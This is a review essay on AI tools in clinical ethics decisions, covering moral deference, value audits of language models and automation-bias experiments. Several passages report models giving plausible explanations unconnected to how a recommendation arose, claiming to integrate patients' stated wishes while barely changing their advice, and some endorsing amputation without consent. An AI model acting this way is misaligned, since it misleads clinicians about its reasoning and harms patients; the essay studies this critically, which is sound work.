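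The case against deferring is much weaker for the preference predictor, because Hills has no objection to trusting others on matters of fact. The doctor could truthfully tell the daughter that most people in her mother's position refuse. But the doctors still have to decide how sure they need to be, which is a moral question. If the estimate is accurate, 30 of every 100 patients with Mrs Pruitt's score would want to continue. Suppose the doctors think that ending life support against a patient's wishes is nine times as bad as sparing her unwanted treatment is good. The formula used to set an alert threshold then gives 90%, so they should stop treatment only if the predicted chance that she would refuse it is higher than that. A doctor who withdrew treatment simply because 70% is more than half would be deferring on how sure to be without noticing it.

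### Reasoning with the patient

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, published in the American Journal of Bioethics in 2024, gives a fuller account of what it means to answer to a patient. It argues that although people often demand a "human in the loop", nobody has said what the human is supposed to do. It draws its answer from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who takes from Kant the idea that people who reason together are "fellow workers". They listen to each other, try to see the point of what the others say, and make claims the others could challenge.

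On this view, patients contribute questions as well as preferences. A patient needs no medical training to ask why her doctor trusts a score, and a doctor who expects that question has a reason to work out an independent justification. The article proposes this as a remedy for automation bias, but its evidence is indirect. It cites research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to justify themselves but did not know on what grounds. But it also reports that attempts to make clinicians more accountable have done little to reduce automation bias. Patients' questions may work better because they are harder to predict, but the article offers no trial of this.

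The article's other main claim is that doctors should integrate ethical principles rather than weigh them against each other. Bioethicists often recommend weighing autonomy against beneficence, but O'Neill objects that there is no scale to weigh them on. She thinks practical judgement should look for a course of action that satisfies all the principles, much as several equations together can narrow down a solution. For Mrs Pruitt, this might mean five more days of antibiotics with good sedation and an agreed stopping point. That plan would respect any hope she had of reaching the wedding and limit her suffering.

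METHAD's design is hard to reconcile with integration. Using a single number for continuing life support assumes that the principles can be added up, and METHAD can propose the five-day plan only if somebody enters it as an option. But integration also has limits. If Mrs Pruitt is no better on the fifth day, the doctor and the daughter may still disagree, and there is no middle option between stopping and continuing. The article accepts that some conflicts will remain and proposes that hospitals settle the general trade-offs through bodies that include patients and staff.

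An obvious objection is that Mrs Pruitt cannot reason with anybody. The article's reply is that the demand should adapt to the situation, which here presumably means reasoning with her daughter. This is reasonable, but the daughter may confuse what she wants with what her mother would want, which is the problem that first prompted proposals for preference predictors.

### The case for deferring

Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this can require deferring to somebody who is more likely to reach the right answer. For example, a doctor might make the right decision in 80 of 100 difficult cases where a colleague would make it in 90. If she relies on her own judgement so that she can act with full understanding, ten more patients get the wrong decision than if she had deferred.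 The argument is especially strong in medicine because the harm from a doctor's insistence on her own moral judgement falls on other people.

Enoch also argues that deference seems "fishy" because moral judgements usually go with emotions about particular things. We expect a doctor to be moved by Mrs Pruitt's suffering, so a doctor who only wants to do whatever is right, and looks up what that is, seems cold. But that doctor can still have made the best available choice.

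The argument depends on having some reason to believe that the adviser is more reliable, which a person sometimes has. Hills describes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why. A doctor who tends to underrate the lives of disabled patients could be in Peter's position and might do well to trust a colleague with a better record.

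It is much harder to show that software has a better record. Researchers could test a preference predictor by asking conscious patients what they would want, then comparing the patients' answers with the tool's predictions and their relatives' guesses. They have no equivalent test for METHAD. Benzinger and colleagues note that experts still disagree about how to measure the quality of ethics consultation by humans. Until experts settle that, nobody can show that METHAD would get 90 cases right where a doctor gets 80, and Enoch's argument gives the doctor no reason to defer to it.

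Hills had taken a harder line in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), arguing that most adults have strong reasons not to rely on other people's moral verdicts, even those of experts. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks that both Hills and Enoch overstate their positions and looks for one in between, on which there is a standing presumption against moral deference that urgency or lack of time can override. On this view, how long the deference lasts matters most. A student who accepts his professor's moral conclusion in class and thinks it through afterwards has done little wrong, but it is more troubling if he still believes it 20 years later only because the professor said so.

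This distinction fits hospital work fairly well. A junior doctor alone at three in the morning might reasonably follow a recommendation and discuss it with a senior colleague the next day, whereas a doctor who followed the same tool for ten years without asking why would clearly be doing what Knutzen objects to. But the student can put off thinking without losing anything, and Mrs Pruitt would be dead by the time anyone reconsidered. Withdrawing life support is also seldom urgent in the way Knutzen requires, because another day of treatment usually keeps both options open.

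### Support short of deference

People who favour these tools mostly do not argue that clinicians should defer to them. They point out that clinicians' moral judgements vary, as when the two oncologists differed on when to talk to Mrs Pruitt, so a patient's care can depend on which doctor is on duty. Hospitals employ clinical ethicists to help with difficult cases, but Benzinger and colleagues report that coverage varies between countries. They also report that doctors and nurses feel more stress when they feel unfit to handle a moral decision, and that this can lead to burnout. Software could offer help at any hour in a small hospital with no ethicist.

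Benzinger and colleagues searched the literature in September 2022 and collected the reasons for and against such tools from 44 publications. They sorted most of the reasons by the four principles of biomedical ethics.

| Principle | Reasons in favour | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Predictions may match an unconscious patient's wishes better than relatives' guesses do | Correlations among other people may replace thought about this patient, and preferences may be too unstable to predict |
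| Beneficence | Evidence about a patient's wishes can help relatives and staff, including in places without an ethics service | A tool that performs well overall can be wrong about an individual, and algorithms struggle with context |
| Nonmaleficence | Advice may relieve the stress of deciding for someone else | Advice that contradicts relatives may add to their stress, and clinicians may lose ethical sensitivity |
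| Justice | A standard assessment may reduce bias | Training data may carry old biases, and institutions may adjust a tool to suit their budgets |

The review lists the reasons scholars gave, but Benzinger and colleagues chose not to grade them. Twenty of the 44 publications were commentaries and only one drew on empirical research. Two tools, METHAD and the preference predictor, accounted for most of the discussion. Scholars argued at length about whether the tools' advice would be any good but wrote almost nothing about how people interact with the software, including what a doctor does after reading the advice.

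The most developed arguments concern autonomy, and they apply directly to the preference predictor. Critics worry that it would treat Mrs Pruitt as a typical 68-year-old with cancer. Its defenders reply that the alternative is usually a relative's guess, which is often wrong. Both points have some force, which suggests using the prediction as a starting estimate. The daughter may know that her mother wanted above all to see the wedding, which the population data would miss, but she may also be the person least able to think calmly about whether her mother would accept two weeks on a ventilator to get there.

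A tool can also help by raising something the clinician missed. Hills does not object to moral advice that the recipient assesses for herself. A program that prompted the doctor to consider the wedding would give her a reason she could weigh for herself, which the 0.3 does not. On this argument, software that lists considerations is more defensible than software that gives a verdict, and a language model could easily produce such a list. But a fluent list may look complete, and the doctor may then stop thinking about what it might have left out.

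### Moral deskilling

Even if a tool's advice is good, relying on it might gradually make clinicians worse at moral judgement. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, adapted this worry from sociologists' debates about factory work, where automation made machinists' practical knowledge less valuable. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots rather than medicine. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, states that people who delegate moral decisions to machines get less practice and lose the skill.

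If this argument holds in hospitals, clinicians who hand some moral decisions to a tool get less practice at making such decisions, so their skill fades or, in trainees, never develops. They then judge worse when they have to decide alone and are less able to notice when the tool is wrong, which gives them more reason to rely on it.

Every link in this chain is an empirical claim. Delegating to a tool may not reduce practice, since a tool that prompts a conversation with the family could give a doctor more practice in moral reasoning. Hills's account offers some support for the claim that skill depends on practice, because she thinks moral understanding consists of abilities that people develop by using them. But her argument is philosophical. Researchers have measured some loss of technical skill among doctors who use AI, but the ability to decide whether to stop treatment may not fade in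 the same way as the ability to find a polyp. Testing the remaining links would require an agreed measure of the quality of someone's moral judgement, which researchers lack. The chain is a plausible hypothesis that has not been tested in clinicians' moral decisions.

Vallor calls the future ambiguous. She thinks technology could also improve moral skills, but she sees market and cultural forces currently doing little to make this happen. Some publications that Benzinger and colleagues reviewed also suggest that these tools could promote ethical competence.

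The risk probably differs between the two tools and between users. A preference predictor might replace the work of finding out what a patient would have wanted, which involves listening to relatives and asking them good questions. METHAD might replace the clinician's judgement itself. An intensive care specialist who decides about life support every week has a lot of skill to lose. A doctor in a small hospital who faces the decision twice a year has less to lose and more to gain from help, but is also less able to spot bad advice.

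### Disagreeing with a machine

Doctors often disagree with colleagues and have ways of dealing with it. If a palliative care nurse thinks a patient's life support should stop and the oncologist doesn't, the oncologist can ask her why. The oncologist may learn that the nurse heard the patient say she dreaded machines, or the nurse may learn that she was wrong to assume the infection was untreatable.

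The oncologist cannot question a score of 0.3 like that, so she cannot tell why the program differs from her. It may have no record of the wedding, it may give more weight to suffering than she does, or somebody may have typed in the wrong diagnosis. She should respond differently in each case. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kempt and Nagel that a second opinion from AI, however accurate, moves the burden of deliberation without removing it. The clinician still has to decide what to do with the opinion, which is hardest when it conflicts with her own.

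Disagreement with a preference predictor is easier to handle than disagreement over what matters, which more information about the patient may not settle. The daughter's view and the tool's output are both about what Mrs Pruitt would want, so the oncologist can ask what the daughter knows that the data would not contain, and adjust the 70% up or down.

Language models can answer questions, which seems an improvement. But if an oncologist asks one why it recommends stopping treatment, its clear, courteous explanation may be a plausible justification that had no part in producing the recommendation. Colleagues also rationalise, but they are accountable for what they say. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. The makers of a preference predictor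 could accept responsibility for its accuracy. A hospital's ethics committee could perhaps do the same for a tool like METHAD, but it would have to be ready to defend recommendations about patients it had never discussed.

### Whether final responsibility means anything

Hospitals usually respond to these worries by leaving the final decision to a clinician. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, quotes the philosopher Adela Cortina on the "vast difference" between using an intelligent system to aid a decision and delegating the decision to it. A doctor could sign an order in either case, so the signature alone doesn't show that the doctor made the decision.

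Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that decision support can turn into "decision substitution". In their view, if no human could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the software has made the decision, and no one can say who is responsible for the result. They describe an algorithm that approves a patient for discharge with physiotherapy at home, although he cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs that are not in his record. A clinician who knows about the stairs can catch the mistake if she has time to think and does not assume the software has already taken his home into account.

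Their test seems too strict. Doctors act on blood results every day without being able to check the chemistry. They are still responsible, because they know roughly how often the results are wrong and what can distort them. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* sets a more workable standard, under which the doctor needs enough information about the tool and its outputs, enough skill to fit those outputs into her decision, and the freedom to depart from them when she has good reason. Whether clinicians feel responsible is a separate matter, since a doctor may feel entirely responsible for advice she was in no position to judge.

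By this standard, a doctor could take real responsibility for relying on a preference predictor if researchers had published its error rates and the hospital allowed her to overrule it. Nobody could publish error rates for METHAD until people agreed on the right answers. She can judge the 0.3 only by working through the reasons for and against keeping Mrs Pruitt on the ventilator. After that, the number adds little unless she rechecks her reasoning because of it and finds something she overlooked.

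## Audits of the values that language models express in clinical dilemmas

If Mrs Pruitt's oncologist asks a language model whether to bring up dying at today's visit, the advice depends on how the model weighs Mrs Pruitt's wishes against her welfare. No developer sets those weights numerically. Anthropic, for example, instructs its Claude models to consider people's autonomy, wellbeing, protection from harm and equal treatment, but does not say how much each should count when they conflict. Asking a model about its values doesn't reliably show how it weighs them either, because models, like physicians, often make choices that don't match their stated values.

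Researchers give language models written dilemmas and infer the models' values from the choices they make. They can't just mark the answers right or wrong, a point Yogatama and Micha (2025) make about kidney allocation in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation*.

### How ValuePrism works

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, the most detailed of these audits, which is built from 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma consists of a patient's story and two mutually exclusive recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. Her parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube today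 and keep her comfortable. Hospital policy and state law permit both.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from patients described in the medical literature, and physicians then reviewed 110 of the drafts. They rejected 60, often because the choice depended on clinical evidence or because it was clear who had the authority to decide. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept, usually heavily. Even with this review, GPT-5.2's role in drafting is a minor concern because it was also one of the models tested.

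Each option in a case has a tag for each of the four principles: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The tagging rules ensure that every choice involves a trade-off. Neither the models nor the physicians who took the test saw the tags.

In January 2026 the researchers gave the cases to 12 models and told each to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. They asked every model about every case ten times, for a total of 6,000 answers. Twenty-five US physicians also answered all 50 cases, once each.

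### From choices to weights

For each value, the researchers subtract the second option's tag from the first option's. The result, Δ, runs from −2 to +2 and measures how strongly the value favours the first option. They then find the four weights *w* that best predict a model's or a physician's choices with the formula

logit *p* = *w*(A)·Δ(A) + *w*(B)·Δ(B) + *w*(N)·Δ(N) + *w*(J)·Δ(J)

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

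Suppose Mrs Pruitt's case were in the set. The options would be to tell her the prognosis today or to wait until after the wedding, as she asked. Telling her today would override her request but let her plan. Waiting would respect her request but expose her to three more weeks of a toxic drug she might have refused. The invented weights below would give an adviser reasons for both options.

| Value | Tell her today | Wait | Δ | Weight | Weight × Δ |
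|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonmaleficence | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Justice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −0.8, so the adviser would recommend telling her today with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^0.8), or about 31% of the time. The audit runs this calculation in reverse, estimating the weights from the choices.

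Finally, the researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, which they call a value profile. The conversion exaggerates the differences between the weights, so that weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 become shares of roughly 66%, 21%, 10% and 3%. A 66% share for autonomy therefore does not mean that autonomy decides two cases out of three.

### Fixed answers to questions that divide doctors

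The models usually gave the same answer each time they were given a case. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases, and the typical model gave at least nine identical answers on 82% of cases. The physicians often disagreed with one another, and on 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models' answers varied no more on those cases than on the others. When Chandak and colleagues retested ten of the models without the instruction to pick an option, 99% of the answers still recommended one.

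This shows that if the oncologist repeats a question to the same model, she learns almost nothing about how much her colleagues would disagree. It doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a doctor, because the comparison is between one model asked ten times and 25 physicians asked once each, and any of those physicians might also have given the same answer ten times.

The written explanations, however, mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally, though they spent more sentences on some values than on others. Another language model labelled the sentences, and two reviewers each rejected about one in seven of the labels they checked. An oncologist who reads one of these answers will probably find her own doubts discussed before the recommendation. She could reasonably conclude that the decision was close, but in most cases the model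 would have made the same recommendation every time if asked nine more times.

### How far the models are from the physicians

The researchers pooled the panel physicians' votes into a single profile and measured how far each model's profile was from it. Eight of the 12 models were no further away than 95% of the individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, compared with the panel's 43.7%. The table shows some of the profiles, including one from a later version of GPT.

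| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Most models fall within the physicians' range in overall distance, but all 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled panel did. Six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians, whose shares ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. The finding that most models fall within the range also depends on the statistical method. A second method, which estimates all the profiles jointly, identified the same four outliers but gave each of four more models a probability above 85% of lying outside the range.

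On the other hand, the stretching makes the gap between 6.1% and 43.7% look larger than the underlying difference in behaviour. Converted back into probabilities, the profiles imply that if the first option were one point better on autonomy and one point worse on beneficence, with nothing else at stake, the physicians would choose autonomy about 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 35%. Since GPT-5.2 nearly always gives the same answer each time it sees a case, the 35% must mean that it chooses autonomy in roughly a third of such cases. Something other than the tags, presumably the details of the story, determines which third.

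The profiles also go out of date. In July 2026 the researchers ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which favoured a different option from GPT-5.2 on 6 of the 50 cases. Its share for autonomy was twice that of GPT-5.2 and just inside the physicians' range. Updating a hospital's software could therefore change the moral advice its doctors receive without anyone intending it.

A model that differs from the physician panel is not necessarily wrong. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through American academic medical centres, who each gave about an hour. Their emphasis on autonomy may reflect American medicine as much as good judgement. GPT-5.2 might have looked less unusual beside a panel from a place where families have more say, as in Mussie's Ethiopian interviews.

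### Disagreement over the tags

These profiles all depend on the tags, which are themselves moral judgements. In the invented case, telling Mrs Pruitt today counts as a violation of her autonomy because she asked to wait. But her oncologist could also defend telling her on grounds of autonomy, since she needs the prognosis to choose. Someone who saw merit in both arguments might give that option a 0. Δ for autonomy would then be −1, the last column would add up to zero, and the same weights would predict an even split instead of 31%. In the audit itself, the choices are fixed, so changing a tag this way changes the weights.

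Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags. On average, two physicians agreed on 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, and only 17% were about whether the option promoted or violated the value. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only 2. The order of the models by distance from the panel changed much less. So the audit gives fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 chooses differently from these physicians, but much weaker evidence about which value any particular model puts first. The eight physicians had also helped build or approve the original set, so outsiders might disagree with the tags more.

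The two-option format also rules out compromises, delays and further questions, because they would make the choices hard to compare. But much of the skill in a case like Mrs Pruitt's lies in finding a third option, such as five more days of antibiotics with an agreed stopping point. The format does not measure how good a model or a physician is at suggesting one.

### Whether the advice follows the patient's wishes

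A model's default priorities would matter less if its advice changed with what the patient wanted. ValuePrism offers limited evidence on this. It tested three models on stories in which phrases that carried a value were reversed, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The models departed from their usual answer 23% of the time, compared with 3% when the story was unchanged. They were clearly responding to the content, but they usually kept their recommendation, which the rest of the story may have justified in some cases.

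*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) describes a small pilot using two stories drawn from care workers' notes, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Basu added to each story either one of 12 statements by the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four models each gave a recommendation and scored it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

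The models reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that included a statement, but their scores shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift. Based on its own tables, the correct figures are 13% to 27%, because the largest possible shift on the scale is 4 points. The published percentages appear to come from dividing by four twice.

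Even the corrected figures understate how much some models' scores shifted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3 when the patient had stated no preference, so its score could shift by at most 2 points in either direction. It shifted by an average of 1.1 points, more than half the maximum. The other three models' scores shifted by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

Nobody has established how much the recommendations should have changed, so it is hard to say whether they changed too little. A patient with chest pain who dislikes side effects, for example, may need the same tests as one who doesn't mind them. The direction of the shifts is more informative. For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance whether treatment should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in the specified direction on all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on six, and Gemini 3 Pro on five. Gemini's score rose by two points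 when the patient wanted to live as long as possible but did not fall when the patient put quality of life first, perhaps partly because it started at 2 and could fall by only one point.

The models acknowledged stated preferences every time, but this is less impressive than it looks because the prompt included an instruction to integrate any such preferences and a true-or-false field for having acknowledged them. Still, the result is a useful warning to the oncologist that a statement in a model's output that it has taken Mrs Pruitt's wish for comfort into account is poor evidence that her wish changed the recommendation.

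The pilot can't support much more than that, because Basu ran each combination only once and relied on scores that the models gave themselves. A recommendation could have changed in substance while its score stayed the same. Basu also tried six modified prompts on GPT-5.2 with the cardiac story. The best two raised the number of shifts in the right direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance. Telling the model to list the patient's values first, perhaps the most obvious remedy, didn't improve the results.

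### Kidneys and textbook cases

Models are similarly decisive in audits of other dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reused experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it fairly often, but the models rarely did.

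People and models mostly agreed when every consideration favoured the same patient. They disagreed when the considerations conflicted, which is when advice would be most wanted. Many models gave priority to drinking little over being young, while people tended to do the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, but people sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Some models also gave less weight to dependants than people did, and one preferred the patient with fewer dependants.

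Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 of the human decisions. Training raised the share of people's choices that the best model predicted from 58% to 77%. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice. The models in this study are now old, and the dilemmas leave out the medical matching and the rules that govern real transplants. The study is better evidence of how models handle conflicting considerations than of the answers a transplant team would get from a model today.

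Cases from ethics teaching are often easier, in that doctors largely agree on the answers. Mugu (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, put 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy, some adapted from a casebook, to three models and five physicians. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The physicians agreed well with each other (0.77), as did the models (0.73), but agreement between each model and the physicians' majority answer ranged from 0 to 0.32. The models matched the physicians on only 22 to 27 of the 44 questions, compared with about 22 expected from coin tosses.

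Reworded prompts raised this to between 38 and 40. One question was about a nine-year-old girl whose teacher had brought her to hospital with a broken elbow. She needed surgery, but not urgently. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, because the operation was in her interest, but no when asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The second question almost gives the answer, and a doctor who knew to ask it would have little need for the model. Mugu also appears to have tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases used to test them, so the gain might not carry over to new cases.

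Models differed most on the most artificial cases. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave 14 models five medical versions of the trolley problem, in which harming one person would save several. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of answers favoured the greater total benefit, and some models endorsed amputating a limb without consent. The exact figures mean little because, with only five dilemmas, changing one answer shifts a model's result by 20 percentage points. The amputation answers are more troubling because they are plainly wrong, unlike most of the choices in these audits.

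### One model for many patients

A hospital that gives all its doctors the same model could spread one set of priorities across everyone it treats, whereas a doctor with firm opinions affects only her own patients. If the 25 physicians split 14 to 11 on a dilemma, and 1,000 patients each saw a different doctor from a population like that, about 560 would get one recommendation and 440 the other. If every doctor followed the same model, all 1,000 would probably get the same recommendation. A patient who asked a second doctor would get a different recommendation about half the time, but asking the same model again would almost never change the answer.

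Using different models in different hospitals would help somewhat. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much value profiles varied among models and how much they varied among physicians. But pairs of models agreed on the decision in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. Changing models is therefore less likely than changing doctors to give a patient a different opinion, and most patients will only have access to the one model their hospital has bought. Some researchers propose consulting a panel of models instead.

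Whether the narrowing is bad is a separate question. Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind, often compare it with planting a single crop, which a single disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that this comparison is too hasty. It defends a more limited objection, that several algorithms are better than one from an informational point of view if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If one model read mammograms much better than its rivals, it might make sense for every hospital to use it. That reason for using a single model doesn't apply to a question like when to tell Mrs Pruitt her prognosis, because there is no agreed way to show that one model's answers are better.

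Variety among doctors is not obviously worth preserving for its own sake. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment explained regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A patient who gets aggressive treatment because of where she lives is no better served than one who gets it because of a model's default. She needs advice that varies with her own wishes. A single model that reliably took account of patients' wishes could serve them better than many doctors with different habits, but the reversed phrases and Basu's pilot suggest that current models do this unevenly.

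The worry about scale also assumes that clinicians follow the model's recommendations. None of these audits tested that, because the models and the people answered separately and no doctor saw a model's answer before making a choice. A doctor's response could depend on whether she expects the advice to contain a value judgement. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany commonly described language models as ethically neutral tools. A doctor who believes that has little reason to ask whose priorities the advice reflects.

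## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To find out whether clinicians check a tool's advice before following it, researchers include some wrong advice and record how many clinicians accept it. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis or treatment.

### How the experiments work

Researchers start with cases whose answers they know, such as mammograms with a confirmed diagnosis, and attach advice to each one. They usually plant the errors, because a good tool is right most of the time and waiting for natural errors would take a great many cases. They let participants believe that all the advice comes from the same AI system. The experiments also have to be short enough for enough doctors to finish, so *Do as AI say* used only eight cases.

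Researchers can record each doctor's answer before and after the advice to see every change, but some doctors would have changed their answers on a second look anyway. Randomly assigning doctors to sound or faulty advice accounts for this but doesn't show which doctors changed which answers.

The important results are the rates of overreliance and underreliance, because overall accuracy can hide both. A doctor who blindly follows a tool that is right 95% of the time will score 95%, which may be better than she would do alone.

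The rates also depend on which cases the researchers count. If researchers record a doctor's answer before she sees the tool's, they can count only the cases in which she was right and the tool was wrong. Overreliance is then the share of those cases in which she gave up her answer. Dividing the same mistakes by all the cases in the experiment gives a much smaller number.

### Radiologists, and physicians with AI training

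*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as giving the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

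These effects are very large, but a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long. Neighbouring categories on the scale can also be hard to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may have seemed more reasonable than a plainly wrong diagnosis would.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

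Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

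Only half of the cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, their scores on the cases with errors differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger than that.

Harm from the wrong advice may not account for all of that gap, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. A physician in the other group who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, while the comparison group was given the answers. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice.

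The trial shows that physicians who took the course could still be misled by wrong advice. It can't show whether they would have done worse without the course, because all of them had taken it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recent work suggests that language models may help doctors more when they come with AI-literacy training. But if a course only made doctors trust the software more, they would follow both its good and its bad advice more often.

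### When the patients contradict the label

None of these physicians learned what happened to their patients. On a ward, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may see the result and become more careful. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether such feedback is enough to make physicians more careful.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. Labels supposedly produced by an AI system described 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, which had 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, which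 had 118, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
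| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The average gap between the ratings for the two groups was 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second. The published test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of about 13 to 24 and 15 to 26. In both experiments, the average gap was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the physicians' individual gaps, which psychologists consider a medium to large effect.

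The physicians had seen enough evidence to doubt the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the "low sensitivity" ones. In both groups, 70% of the treated patients would have recovered, or about 19 and 12 patients respectively.

Some of the error had little to do with AI. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are very close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they thought it worked better for one group.

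Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public. They concede that the physicians' deference may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease or about how well anyone had tested the system. This is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but it is weaker for the ratings they gave after 60 patients. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a human specialist, so the physicians may have deferred to the labels regardless of their source.

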